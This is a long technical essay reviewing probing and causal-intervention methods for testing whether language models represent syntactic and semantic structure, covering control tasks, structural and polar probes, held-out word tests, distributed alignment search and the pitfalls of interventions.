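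Hewitt and Liang found much the same with real data. They probed ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, for 45 parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the network's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

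Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because it could identify words more easily there.

A control task detects only the shortcut it was built to detect. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which is therefore too strong for compositional structure. If every noun is the agent in half its sentences, memorising a label for each noun gives only 50% accuracy on the real task, and the shortcut to rule out is word order. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar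 problem. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed, and activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often. The paper therefore assigns random labels to positions instead of words. A second control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 of the main probes outperform it.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task's random labels must come from the probe alone. Its prompting method scored 74% on a control task for parts of speech, which made it look like the least selective method, although another of the paper's tests had suggested the opposite. I think the objection is right, because an activation that identifies a word contains everything needed to look up that word's random label. Selectivity therefore partly measures how easy the words are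 to identify.

Testing a probe on words absent from its training data avoids the problem of memorisation. Hewitt and Liang note that no probe can beat chance on the control task for such words, because it could not have memorised their labels.

### Probes for syntax trees

A label for each word is not yet a structure. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, which tries to recover a sentence's whole syntax tree. In the kind of tree they used, each word attaches to the word it depends on. In "the cat chases the mouse", both "cat" and "mouse" attach to "chases", so "cat" is one link from "chases" and two links from "mouse". The probe is a matrix B, chosen so that

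‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

Training minimises the average gap between the two sides over all pairs of words in many sentences. To recover a tree, the tester connects all the words using the set of links with the shortest total length.

Suppose B maps "chases" to [0, 0], "cat" to [1, 0] and "mouse" to [0, 1]. The squared distances are then 1 from the verb to each noun and 2 between the nouns, as in the tree. But "the mouse chases the cat" has the same distances, so we can't determine who chases whom from a probe that measures only distance.

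Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, added direction to distance. Their polar probe uses the distance between two words to tell whether they are related, and the direction to tell the type of relation. In the example, the subject would always lie in the direction [1, 0] from its verb and the object in the direction [0, 1], so reversing the sentence would swap the nouns' positions. An extra term in the training objective pushes relations of the same type to be parallel and relations of different types to be at right angles. This is a claim about shared properties, because the direction from a verb to its subject should be the same whatever the two words are.

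On layer 16 of three models, the polar probe scored 95% at telling whether two links were of the same type, where chance is 50%. The structural probe scored 74% and the raw activations 80%. The score for raw activations is a reason for caution, because it probably reflects the words themselves. Verbs have similar activations to each other, as do nouns, so the difference between two words' activations helps predict their likely relation in any sentence.

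In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested how much such probes depend on the words. They trained two probes on ordinary English and tested them on sentences in which pseudowords replaced many of the real words, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". With the probe trained directly to predict the links, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across three models. BERT still beat a baseline without context by 20.4 points. With the structural probe, GPT-2 did slightly worse than a rule that links each word to its neighbour.

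Hall Maudslay and Cotterell caution that the drop may come from a weakness in the probes, not the models. Another problem is that a pseudoword is new to the language model as well as to the probe. Real words left out of the probe's training data make a fairer test, because the language model has been trained on them.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) later found other weaknesses. A distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In sentences like "the mouse by the cat moves", the probes tended to link "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse". Word predictability made little difference.

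Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored 42 grammatical relations separately. Even after they controlled for distance, the structural probe did worse on relations whose heads, the words that other words attach to, were more varied in meaning. They interpret this as a limit on how abstractly models represent syntax, since a rule that used only shared properties should work equally well however varied the words are. But the probe uses one matrix for every head, so the limit could again lie in the probe.

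### Polar probes for situations described in text

In May 2026 an overlapping team took the polar probe beyond grammar. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, asked whether activations record a situation that the model has just read about. They used five domains:

- the order of variables by size ("x is greater than z")
- the layout of objects on a grid ("the ball is left of the plane")
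- social interactions ("the pilot follows the teacher")
- family trees
- metro maps

Each situation is a graph, with entities as points and relations as labelled arrows. The team described every graph in many ways by shuffling the sentences and sometimes reversing them, so that "James is the dad of Joseph" became "Joseph is the son of James". After each description they added a question naming all the entities in a fixed order, such as "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?", and took the activations at those names. By the time the model reaches these names, it has read the whole description, and the distance between any two of them doesn't depend on which sentences mentioned them together.

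They trained a separate probe for each domain and layer, using 30 graphs with 20 descriptions each, and tested it on 50 new graphs. The score was a rank correlation between the probe's output and the true graph, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores peaked around layers 12 to 15, at about 0.80 for the presence of a relation and 0.50 to 0.70 for its type. Probes on an untrained copy of the model scored close to 0. About 32 dimensions were enough to get most of the performance, and scores rose with model size and with further training of the language model.

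The scores fell as the graphs grew. For social interactions and metro maps, adding two entities cut the probe's score for relation type by more than half. For family trees, the probe could read relation types fairly well even from the earliest layers. The team attributes this to the names, which give clues about the relation, since "James" is more likely to be a father than a mother.

These main scores came from new graphs but familiar words, because each domain used the same 13 names throughout. The team also tested the probes on 13 names that had not occurred in training. New wordings for the relations, such as "assists" for "helps", lowered the scores modestly, while new names lowered them much more. The scores stayed well above chance, so the directions are at least partly general, but the size of the drop suggests that the probes had also learned something specific to the original 13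 names.

The team tested text closer to ordinary writing only for grid layouts. Probes trained on the controlled sentences still scored well above chance on descriptions written by a language model and on a multilingual set in Italian, Spanish, French and English. This is encouraging, but grid layouts are the domain in which relations most obviously resemble directions in space.

Two further experiments connected the probes to the model's answers. When the team asked questions such as "Which variable is immediately greater than y?", larger errors in relation type went with lower scores for the correct answer. Errors in the presence of a relation showed no such link. The team also steered the model by taking the probe's direction p for a relation, mapping it back into the space of activations as v, and adding a multiple of v to the activation of the correct entity:

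h → h + α·v

In the middle layers, adding v made the correct answer more likely and subtracting v made it less likely, so the directions have some influence on the output. However, the experiment only compared adding a direction with subtracting it. It would be more convincing if it had also tried random directions of the same length and tested whether changing a relation makes the model name the entity that the new relation implies.

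### Designing a held-out filler test

A polar probe should work on names it wasn't trained on if the directions depend only on the relations. The same should hold for any rule that uses only shared properties, and a held-out filler test checks whether it does.

A random split of the sentences does not test whether a model represents roles in the same way across words. Suppose a model records roles separately for each word, using activations of three numbers. For "doctor" the agent is [1, 0, 0] and the patient is [−1, 0, 0]. For "lawyer" they are [0, 1, 0] and [0, −1, 0], and for "driver" [0, 0, 1] and [0, 0, −1]. No single number represents "agent" in general, but a probe with weights [1, 1, 1] gives +1 for every agent and −1 for every patient. A random split leaves examples of all three words in the training set, so the probe learns these weights and scores 100% on the test sentences.

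If we train the probe without any sentence that contains "driver", its weights are [1, 1, 0]. The score for "driver" is then 0 in both roles, so the probe cannot distinguish them. If the model had used a fourth number that was +1 for any agent and −1 for any patient, a probe with weight on that number would have worked for "driver" too.

A good design also has to remove the other giveaways. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, built theirs from families of four sentences that cross the role of one noun with its position, and repeated this in several grammatical constructions. With "doctor" and "lawyer", two of the constructions could look like this:

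| Role of "doctor" | Position | Active or passive | Cleft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | First | The doctor helped the lawyer. | It was the doctor who helped the lawyer. |
| Agent | Second | The lawyer was helped by the doctor. | It was the lawyer who the doctor helped. |
| Patient | First | The doctor was helped by the lawyer. | It was the doctor who the lawyer helped. |
| Patient | Second | The lawyer helped the doctor. | It was the lawyer who helped the doctor. |

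"Doctor" is the agent in half the sentences, and the first noun is the agent in half, so neither the word nor its position predicts the role by itself. In the active and passive sentences, position and the word "by" together do predict it. The clefts matter because a probe that had learned only to check for "by" would fail on them.

With 20 pairs of nouns and 10 verbs, this gives 20 × 4 × 2 × 10 = 1,600 sentences, or 80 for each pair. The tester trains the probe on 16 pairs and tests it on the other four, and does this five times so that every pair is left out once. No noun may belong to two pairs. Keeping near-synonyms on the same side of the split also helps, because a probe that has memorised "doctor" may succeed on "physician" only because the two words are similar. In a second version, the tester trains the probe on actives and passives and tests it on clefts.

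The choice of token can limit a probe's accuracy. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activation at "doctor" is identical in "The doctor helped the lawyer" and "The doctor was helped by the lawyer", because the model has not yet processed the verb. A perfect probe at the nouns would therefore be right on half of the first nouns and all of the second nouns, or 75% overall.

Reading the activations at the full stop avoids this but creates a problem with the labels. If +1 means "the doctor is the agent" for one pair and "the teacher is the agent" for another, the training labels don't determine which noun +1 refers to in a new pair. Dawlah and colleagues found that probes at the end of the sentence scored up to 0.989 on familiar pairs but below chance on unseen ones, perhaps partly for this reason.

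Adding a question that names both people, as in the polar-probe study, solves both problems. If the question is "Who are the doctor and the lawyer?", the tester can read each noun at its second mention and label it +1 if it was the agent. The label then means the same thing for every word. The order of the names in the question should vary independently of the roles.

### Semantic relations between unseen words

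Diera and Scherp ran a large test on held-out words in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (March 2026). They took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet, a dictionary that records how words are related, for each of five classes: synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (more general terms, such as "animal" for "dog"), hyponyms (more specific terms, such as "beagle" for "dog") and unrelated words. They put each pair into sentences such as "The word A relates to B" and averaged the activations over all tokens. No word occurred in both the training and the test pairs.

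In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe at the best layer recognised 98% of antonyms, 84% of hyponyms, 75% of hypernyms and 74% of synonyms. Probes on the two smaller models, GPT-2 and Pythia 70M, scored lower, but antonyms were still the easiest to recognise and synonyms the hardest. Since all the test words were new to the probe, it cannot have memorised their labels.

The probe could still have recognised what kinds of words tend to occur in each class. Diera and Scherp tested for this by turning "The word animal relates to dog" into "The word dog relates to animal" and swapping the labels for hypernymy and hyponymy. A probe that reads the direction of the relation should do equally well on both versions. The table gives the probe's accuracy before and after the reversal.

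| Model | Hypernymy | Hyponymy | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.43 | 0.67 → 0.64 |
| GPT-2 | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.74 → 0.45 | 0.75 → 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.65 | 0.91 → 0.91 |

Accuracy fell by 0.07 to 0.09 for hypernymy and by 0.24 to 0.29 for hyponymy. Diera and Scherp conclude that the models encode word hierarchies with a bias towards hypernymy.

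I am not sure the figures support this. The correct answer for a reversed hyponymy pair is hypernymy, so the larger fall is a failure to recognise hypernymy in pairs that came from the hyponymy set. The two sets contained different pairs, and if the probe had partly learned which kinds of words each set contained, reversing a pair would change the correct answer but not that cue. Training on every pair in both orders would remove the cue. Averaging over all the tokens may also have obscured word order.

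Diera and Scherp then selected the few hundred sparse autoencoder features with the largest weights in a probe. In Llama, injecting a relation's features into unrelated pairs raised the share of pairs that the probe assigned to that relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Removing the features changed the probe's answer from correct to incorrect in 62% of antonym pairs, 41% of hyponym pairs, 35% of hypernym pairs and 24% of synonym pairs. The effects were much weaker in the smaller models, and random features had less than a tenth of the effect.

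Diera and Scherp make clear that all these effects are changes in the probe's decision, not in the model's output. They chose the features because the probe gave them large weights, so it is unsurprising that changing them changes the probe's decision. The experiment shows that a small set of features carries much of the information the probe uses. Testing whether the model uses those features requires interventions that measure its output.

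### When a probe fails on new words

A probe trained on too few words can miss a general rule, so its failure to transfer to unseen words does not prove that the model treats each word separately. Simple algebra shows how easily a probe can miss a rule this way.

Suppose the activation for a word as agent is the sum of a shared vector of length 1, which is the same for all agents, and a private vector of length c, which belongs to that word. For patients, both vectors change sign. Let all these vectors be at right angles, and train a probe on n words, choosing the smallest weights that score every agent +1 and every patient −1. The probe's score for a new agent is then

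n / (n + c²)

If c is 5, a probe trained on two pairs of nouns (four words) gives a new agent a score of only 4/29, or about 0.14. Random variation in real activations could easily hide a score that small. With 100 words, the score is 100/125, or 0.8. The shared vector is equally strong in both cases, but with four words the probe can fit the labels more easily by relying on the private vectors. Dawlah and colleagues had three pairs and trained on two at a time, and the polar probes had 13 names for each domain. Weak transfer in either study is therefore poor evidence against a general rule.

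To address this, the tester should vary the number of training words and plot the accuracy on unseen ones. If accuracy climbs steadily with more training words, the earlier failures came from the probe. The tester should also use the same split to train a probe for a property the model almost certainly represents generally, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. If that probe fails too, the test is too weak to show anything about roles.

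If accuracy on unseen words stays at chance as the number of training words rises from 10 to 100, while the probe for singular and plural transfers well, that is strong evidence against a shared linear direction for agents at that layer and token. A general rule of another form could still exist. For instance, in a tensor product representation the role multiplies the filler, so there may be no single direction that means "agent" for every word. The tester would then have to fit the role-filler equation and check its predictions on the same held-out words.

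## Changing activations to test whether the model uses the structure

A probe can detect structure that the model never uses, because the later layers hardly respond to some directions in the residual stream. To test whether the model uses the structure, a researcher has to change the activation and observe the output.

### Readable but unused

Suppose two entries in an activation both indicate whether the subject is plural, the first cleanly and the second with some noise. A probe will rely mostly on the first. If the later layers read only the second, changing the first won't affect the verb, even though the model does use information about plurals. So when an edit along a probe's direction has no effect, it can mean either that the model doesn't use the property or that it reads it from somewhere else.

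Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared probes with edits in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. By the first point, step 1,000 of 143,000, a linear probe could already read the target property almost perfectly. Xun added the probe's direction to the activation and measured how much more likely this made the right answer relative to its closest competitor. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was within the range that random directions produced. The edit made the right answer less likely in four early cases and more likely in one case. Stronger edits along the same direction did not help.

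Xun concludes that properties become readable before they become causal. The evidence about readability is strong, although a property that a probe can read so early may be identifiable from the words alone. The evidence about causes is weaker. For the two largest models, the measurement noise (about 0.03) was greater than the largest effect found anywhere in the study (0.016). Xun also tested only the probe's direction, so the models may have used the same property along a different direction.

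Deleting a direction can have a much clearer effect. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, studied one-layer transformers trained on strings that interleave several kinds of bracket, each of which has to balance. These are called counter languages because one counter for each kind of bracket is enough to check a string. A probe could read from the activations how many brackets of a given kind were still open. Singh took the main direction w that the probe used, scaled it to length 1, and removed it from each activation h:

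h → h − (w·h)w

The share of strings that the model handled without a single mistake fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions made no difference.

The output layer evidently depends on w, but the model may not be using it as a count. A closing bracket is legal exactly when at least one bracket of its kind is open, so the direction for the count probably overlaps with the direction for whether a closing bracket is legal. Singh edited only the final activations, which go straight to the output layer. The control is also weak, because a random direction in a 64-dimensional space carries on average only 1/64 of the variation.

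### The interchange procedure

Replacing a value tests a more specific claim than deleting it, because the hypothesis then predicts a particular new output. An interchange intervention is a form of activation patching in which a causal hypothesis predicts the result in advance. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small program with named variables.
2. Choose a base input and a source input, run the model on both, and record the activations at one layer and token.
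3. Run the model on the base input again, but replace the part of the activation thought to hold one variable with the same part from the source run.
4. Work out what the program would output if that variable had its source value and everything else had its base value. Compare this with the model's output.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that shows why the prediction matters. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesized program has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other person's name.

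Let the source be a similar text in which Tom and Ann find the mango and Tom gives it away, so that its answer is "Ann". The giver is the second person named in the base but the first in the source. If the swap transfers only this variable, the model should treat Juana as the giver and answer "Kristi". If the swap did nothing, the model would still answer "Juana", and if it copied the source's answer, the model would answer "Ann".

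Interchange accuracy is the share of base–source pairs on which the model's output after the swap matches the program's. Here are five pairs with invented outputs:

| Base: people (giver) | Source: people (giver) | Predicted answer | Model's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juana, Kristi (Kristi) | Tom, Ann (Tom) | Kristi | Kristi | yes |
| Omar, Lena (Omar) | Raj, Eve (Eve) | Omar | Omar | yes |
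| Paul, Ida (Ida) | Max, Zoe (Max) | Ida | Zoe | no |
| Nora, Finn (Nora) | Carl, Mia (Mia) | Nora | Finn | no |
| Hugo, Vera (Vera) | Leo, Amy (Amy) | Hugo | Hugo | yes |

The accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. In the third pair the swap carried over the source's answer, and in the fourth it had no effect. The last pair is a weak test because the variable has the same value in both texts, so even a swap that did nothing would count as correct. If half of the pairs were like this, such a swap would score 50%. A tester should therefore separately report the accuracy on the pairs where the values differ, which is 2/4 here.

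### Learning what to swap

The hypothesis doesn't specify which part of the activation to swap. Swapping the whole activation may transfer the source's answer as well as the variable, and a single neuron rarely holds only one variable. Zhang and McCoy constructed their patches from role-filler products, but most researchers use training to find the right part.

The usual method is distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed. In its simplest form, it looks for one direction a, of length 1, and exchanges only what lies along it. If b is the base activation and s is the source activation, the new activation is

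b + (s·a − b·a)a

For example, let b = [3, 1], s = [1, 5] and a = [0.6, 0.8]. Then b·a is 2.6 and s·a is 4.6, so the swap adds 2 × [0.6, 0.8] to the base and gives [4.2, 2.6]. The new activation matches the source along a and the base at right angles to a.

Training adjusts the direction a to make the model's outputs after the swap match the program's as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. The tester then measures interchange accuracy on new pairs. Unlike a probe, which is trained on labels for activations, this search uses how the rest of the model responds to an edited activation. Versions with several directions rotate the activation, exchange some of the coordinates, and rotate back.

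The standard for success is causal abstraction. A program is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be translated into the program's states in a way that preserves the effects of interventions. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the program. In practice, researchers intervene only with values that real inputs produce, and interchange accuracy estimates how often the two resulting states agree.

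### When the alignment map does the work

An alignment map is any reversible function that turns an activation into a list of variables to swap. A rotation is a restrictive kind of alignment map, and the definition allows others. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any alignment map is allowed and interventions use only values that real inputs produce, then under fairly mild assumptions every program that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it.

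The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs never produce exactly the same activation and that, at each layer, some activation leads to each possible output. A flexible enough map can therefore identify the base and the source from the swapped variables, look up the answer that the program requires, and return an activation that produces it. A lookup table thus meets the definition, much as in the trivial cases of Montague's equation.

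The problem also appears in experiments. On the task with Juana and Kristi, a non-linear alignment map reached perfect interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. At least early in training, the method must have come from the map rather than the model.

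If the map between activations and the structure must be linear, the test may miss information that the model encodes in other ways. Without that restriction, the test can succeed even if the model doesn't use the structure. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

Linear maps may be enough for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although some exist in small recurrent networks. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy followed the model's own fairly closely. But it was sometimes higher than the model's, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

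A better safeguard is to test the map on new words. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from some names and apply it to others. A held-out filler test is therefore as important for interventions as for probes, and it doesn't require knowing in advance how the model encodes the variable. A flexible map could still learn a general rule of its own, so the tester should also run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights.

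### One direction for seven constructions

In "I know who the man liked", the object of "liked" is "who", which appears at the front of the clause instead of after the verb. Linguists call the fronted word or phrase the filler (a narrower sense than the one used for roles) and the empty place after the verb the gap. Most theories of syntax treat questions, relative clauses and several other constructions as cases of the same dependency between filler and gap. If a language model also represents them as one dependency, it should use the same direction in its activations for all of them.

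Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested this with distributed alignment search on Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used seven constructions:

- embedded questions after "know" ("I know who the man liked")
- embedded questions after "wonder"
- direct questions ("Who did the man like?")
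- restrictive relative clauses ("The boy who the man liked was …")
- clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked")
- pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was …")
- topicalization ("Actually, the boy the man liked")

Each sentence with a gap had a partner without one. After "I know who the man liked", a full stop can follow, but "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". The researchers trained a direction on pairs like this, then copied the activation's value along that direction from the sentence with a gap into the one without. If the swap works, the model should now predict a full stop.

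They measured the effect by how far the swap shifts the odds between the two continuations. Suppose that before the swap the model gives "him" a probability of 0.8 and the full stop 0.1, and afterwards 0.2 and 0.6. The score is log(0.8/0.1) + log(0.6/0.2), which is log 24, or about 3.2. A score of zero means the swap did not change the odds.

In one experiment, a direction trained on all the constructions but one also worked on the one left out. In sentences with one clause, the effect was significantly larger at every word position than in two controls. One control concerned subject-verb agreement. The other had the same final words as some of the test sentences but no fronted phrase, so the shared direction is unlikely to be just a signal that the sentence is about to end.

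They also varied whether the fronted phrase referred to something animate ("who") or inanimate ("what"). The table shows the average scores that their regression implies for the 1.4-billion-parameter model at four positions in sentences like "I know who the man liked".

| Test sentences | "who" | "the" | "man" | "liked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar construction, same animacy | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 11.6 |
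| Familiar construction, different animacy | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| New construction, same animacy | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| New construction, different animacy | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 6.8 |

At three of the four positions, a direction worked better on a new construction with the same animacy than on a familiar one with different animacy. Boguraev and colleagues call this a lexical boost, after the finding that people repeat a sentence structure more readily when some of the words also repeat. The boost was at least as large at the verb in the two bigger models.

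The boost counts against a composition rule that uses only shared properties. Here, "who" and "what" are both objects of a later verb, and on the usual analysis nothing else about them matters to the gap. If the rule used only this property, a direction learned from one word should work just as well for the other. It kept about 60% of its effect at the verb and less than a third at the fronted word, so the model's representation of the gap seems to depend partly on what is missing.

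There are two less damaging explanations. The test compares a full stop with "him" in the animate sentences and with "it" in the inanimate ones, so a direction trained on the animate sentences may partly be a direction for suppressing "him". Training on only one kind of sentence also does nothing to separate a general signal for gaps from one that accompanies animate words, a weakness shared by probes trained on few words. Training on both kinds together, and then comparing the full stop with a continuation common to both, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

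A tester could instead decide beforehand that the rule may use animacy, just as the passive may use singular and plural. The boost would then not count against the claim, but the claim would be narrower. Boguraev and colleagues ask how systematic a behaviour must be to count as following a rule, and point out that people's grammar may be just as fuzzy. That is a fair question about people, but the exchange condition gives a definite answer for a rule once the tester has listed the properties it may use.

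Two other facts limit how general the rule can be. Directions from one-clause sentences lost much of their effect partway through sentences like "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", and regained some of it only towards the second verb. The constructions in the test could be new, but the sentences came from the same templates as the training sentences, so the experiment did not test the rule on held-out nouns and verbs.

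### How the shared direction develops

In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) repeated the experiment during the training of a much smaller model. The model was trained on about 100 million words from the BabyLM project, whose text imitates what an English-speaking child encounters by the age of 12. They compared direct questions, which are common, with topicalization, which is very rare.

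For directions trained and tested on questions, the average score rose from about 0.8 after one million tokens to 10.6 after 100 million. A direction learned from questions scored 6.2 on topicalization, compared with 9.8 for topicalization's own direction. A direction learned from topicalization scored 7.8 on questions, compared with 10.6 for the direction learned from questions. By this measure, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the effect carries over between the two constructions. Matching animacy again increased the effect, by 0.67 on average.

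Desai and Nair expected better transfer from the common construction to the rare one, but found the opposite. The difference disappeared at later stages of training. They conclude that the model learns a shared representation that remains sensitive to particular words and constructions, and that it needs far more text than children do. Children show signs of understanding such sentences at around 18 months, but the model's scores were still only about 3 after 10 million tokens, roughly what a child hears by the age of two to five.

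The evidence for a shared direction is weaker here than in the larger study. The main comparisons included no control without a gap. Both constructions also end in a punctuation mark where their counterparts need an object, so a direction that represents the end of a sentence could produce some of the transfer.

### Edits that change too much

A swap can change the intended property but also damage others. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, score the two effects separately. They train two probes on unedited activations, one for the target property and one for a property that should stay the same.

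Completeness is the probability that the first probe gives to the new value after the edit. Selectivity is 1 minus the shift in the second probe's probabilities, where the shift is measured as a fraction of the largest possible shift. (A probe's selectivity is a different measure, which compares real and random labels.) For example, if the first probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after an edit from singular to plural, completeness is 0.9. If the second probe's probabilities move from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, the shift is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is about 0.82 here.

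The table compares four ways of changing the subject from singular to plural, or the reverse, in sentences from Wikipedia. The property to preserve is the number of another noun, such as "cabinet" in "the keys near the cabinet". Three methods use a probe to choose the edit. AlterRep pushes the activation across a linear probe's boundary, while FGSM and PGD follow a probe's gradient in one step and several steps, respectively. HDMI, the team's own method, uses no probe and moves the activation in the direction that most increases the probability of the new verb form relative to the old one.

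| Method | Llama 3 8B: completeness | Selectivity | Pythia 70M: completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

On Pythia, AlterRep nearly always changed the subject's number but also badly disturbed the other noun's number. FGSM didn't disturb the other noun's number, but it often failed to change the subject's. Tasks with filler-gap sentences were the hardest. On one of them, HDMI had a completeness of 1.00 on Llama but a selectivity of only 0.47.

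HDMI is better suited to controlling a model than to explaining it. Khorasani and colleagues made their edits at the final layer, where the method amounts to adding the output layer's vector for "are" and subtracting the one for "is". This changes the verb whether or not the model has represented the subject as plural. High completeness doesn't show that the model uses the structure either, because it measures what a probe can decode from the edited activation, not what the model does with it.

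Side effects are common because the directions of a model's features are only nearly at right angles. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.3, moving an activation by 10 along one changes the reading along the other by 3. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) proved an upper bound on the average output error that such overlaps cause in a simplified linear model. The part of the bound that depends on the edit grows with the square of the edit's size and with the average squared overlap between features.

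They then reduced the overlap by placing a sparse autoencoder inside Gemma 2 2B, penalizing features that were not nearly at right angles, and fine-tuning the model around the autoencoder. In one test, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" while the model solved a problem about Mike's letters. The model wrote about Aquaman and still got the right answer, 624 pages. Stronger penalties made such replacements cleaner without lowering accuracy on school mathematics problems. But the method changes the model, so a clean edit afterwards is not evidence about how the original model worked.

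### Right answers by the wrong route

Combining parts of two activations can also produce one that the model never produces itself. If two entries always rise and fall together, so that natural activations look like [1, 1] or [5, 5], replacing only the first entry of [1, 1] with the first entry of [5, 5] gives [5, 1]. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that a wide range of intervention methods often do this. The unnatural activation does no harm if later layers ignore the difference. But it can set off computations that never occur on real text, and these may happen to give the predicted answer.

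Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily researchers could be misled by interventions that succeed through pathways the model doesn't normally use. They planted extra pathways in four language models, including GPT-2 and two Pythia models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to unusual activations. The researchers switched them off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. Distributed alignment search tended to find the planted pathways when run on the modified models. On a task with "he" and "she", the planted pathways accounted for more than half of the model's preference in 81% to 100% of the successful interventions. This did not hold for one kind of pathway, which was designed to keep every neuron within its normal range.

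Measuring how far an edited activation lies from natural ones was misleading on this task, because edits that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than other successful edits did. Liu and Chen had more success by limiting each neuron in later layers to the values it takes in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the model's preference disappeared. This worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

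In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on pushing neurons outside their normal range. This is somewhat reassuring about the filler-gap results on Pythia, although the tasks were different. In Qwen2.5-7B, when the search had to avoid the directions that normally carry the information, about 30% of successful interventions on an agreement task depended on such abnormal activity.

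A swap can mislead even if it uses only directions that are active on ordinary text. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a model that handles subject-verb agreement correctly. The neuron registers the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the rest of the model. One false hypothesis about this model is that a feminine subject requires a plural verb.

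Suppose the first entry of the activation is the new neuron, which is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the second is the direction that controls the verb, which is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" is then [−3, −1] and "the woman next to the counter" is [3, −1]. Swapping the component along the direction halfway between the two axes from the woman's sentence into the man's adds 3 to both entries. This gives [0, 2], so the model now continues with "are". The reverse swap gives [0, −4] and leaves the verb singular. Each swap turns a difference in gender into a change along the direction for number. Both results therefore match the false hypothesis, although gender plays no part in how the model chooses a verb.

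The model's ordinary behaviour would show that this hypothesis is wrong, since the model normally continues "the woman next to the counter" with "is". The error is harder to notice when a hypothesis gives the right answers on ordinary text and is wrong only about the location. Sutter and colleagues found parasite features in experiments on agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

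Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a related illusion in 2024, in which an intervention combines a direction that later layers ignore with a normally dormant pathway. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using ignored directions in an intervention is not inherently wrong. Their reply is reasonable if the claim is only that an edit can control the output. Claiming that the model itself uses the direction requires more evidence, because a swap can succeed even if the model does not connect the part of the direction that varies with the input to the part that affects the output.

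A useful check is to run the same search for a rule that the model almost certainly does not follow. For the filler-gap sentences, the rule could be that a clause needs an object after "what" but not after "who". If the search finds a direction for this rule that works nearly as well as the one for real gaps, a high score on real gaps is poor evidence that the model represents them.

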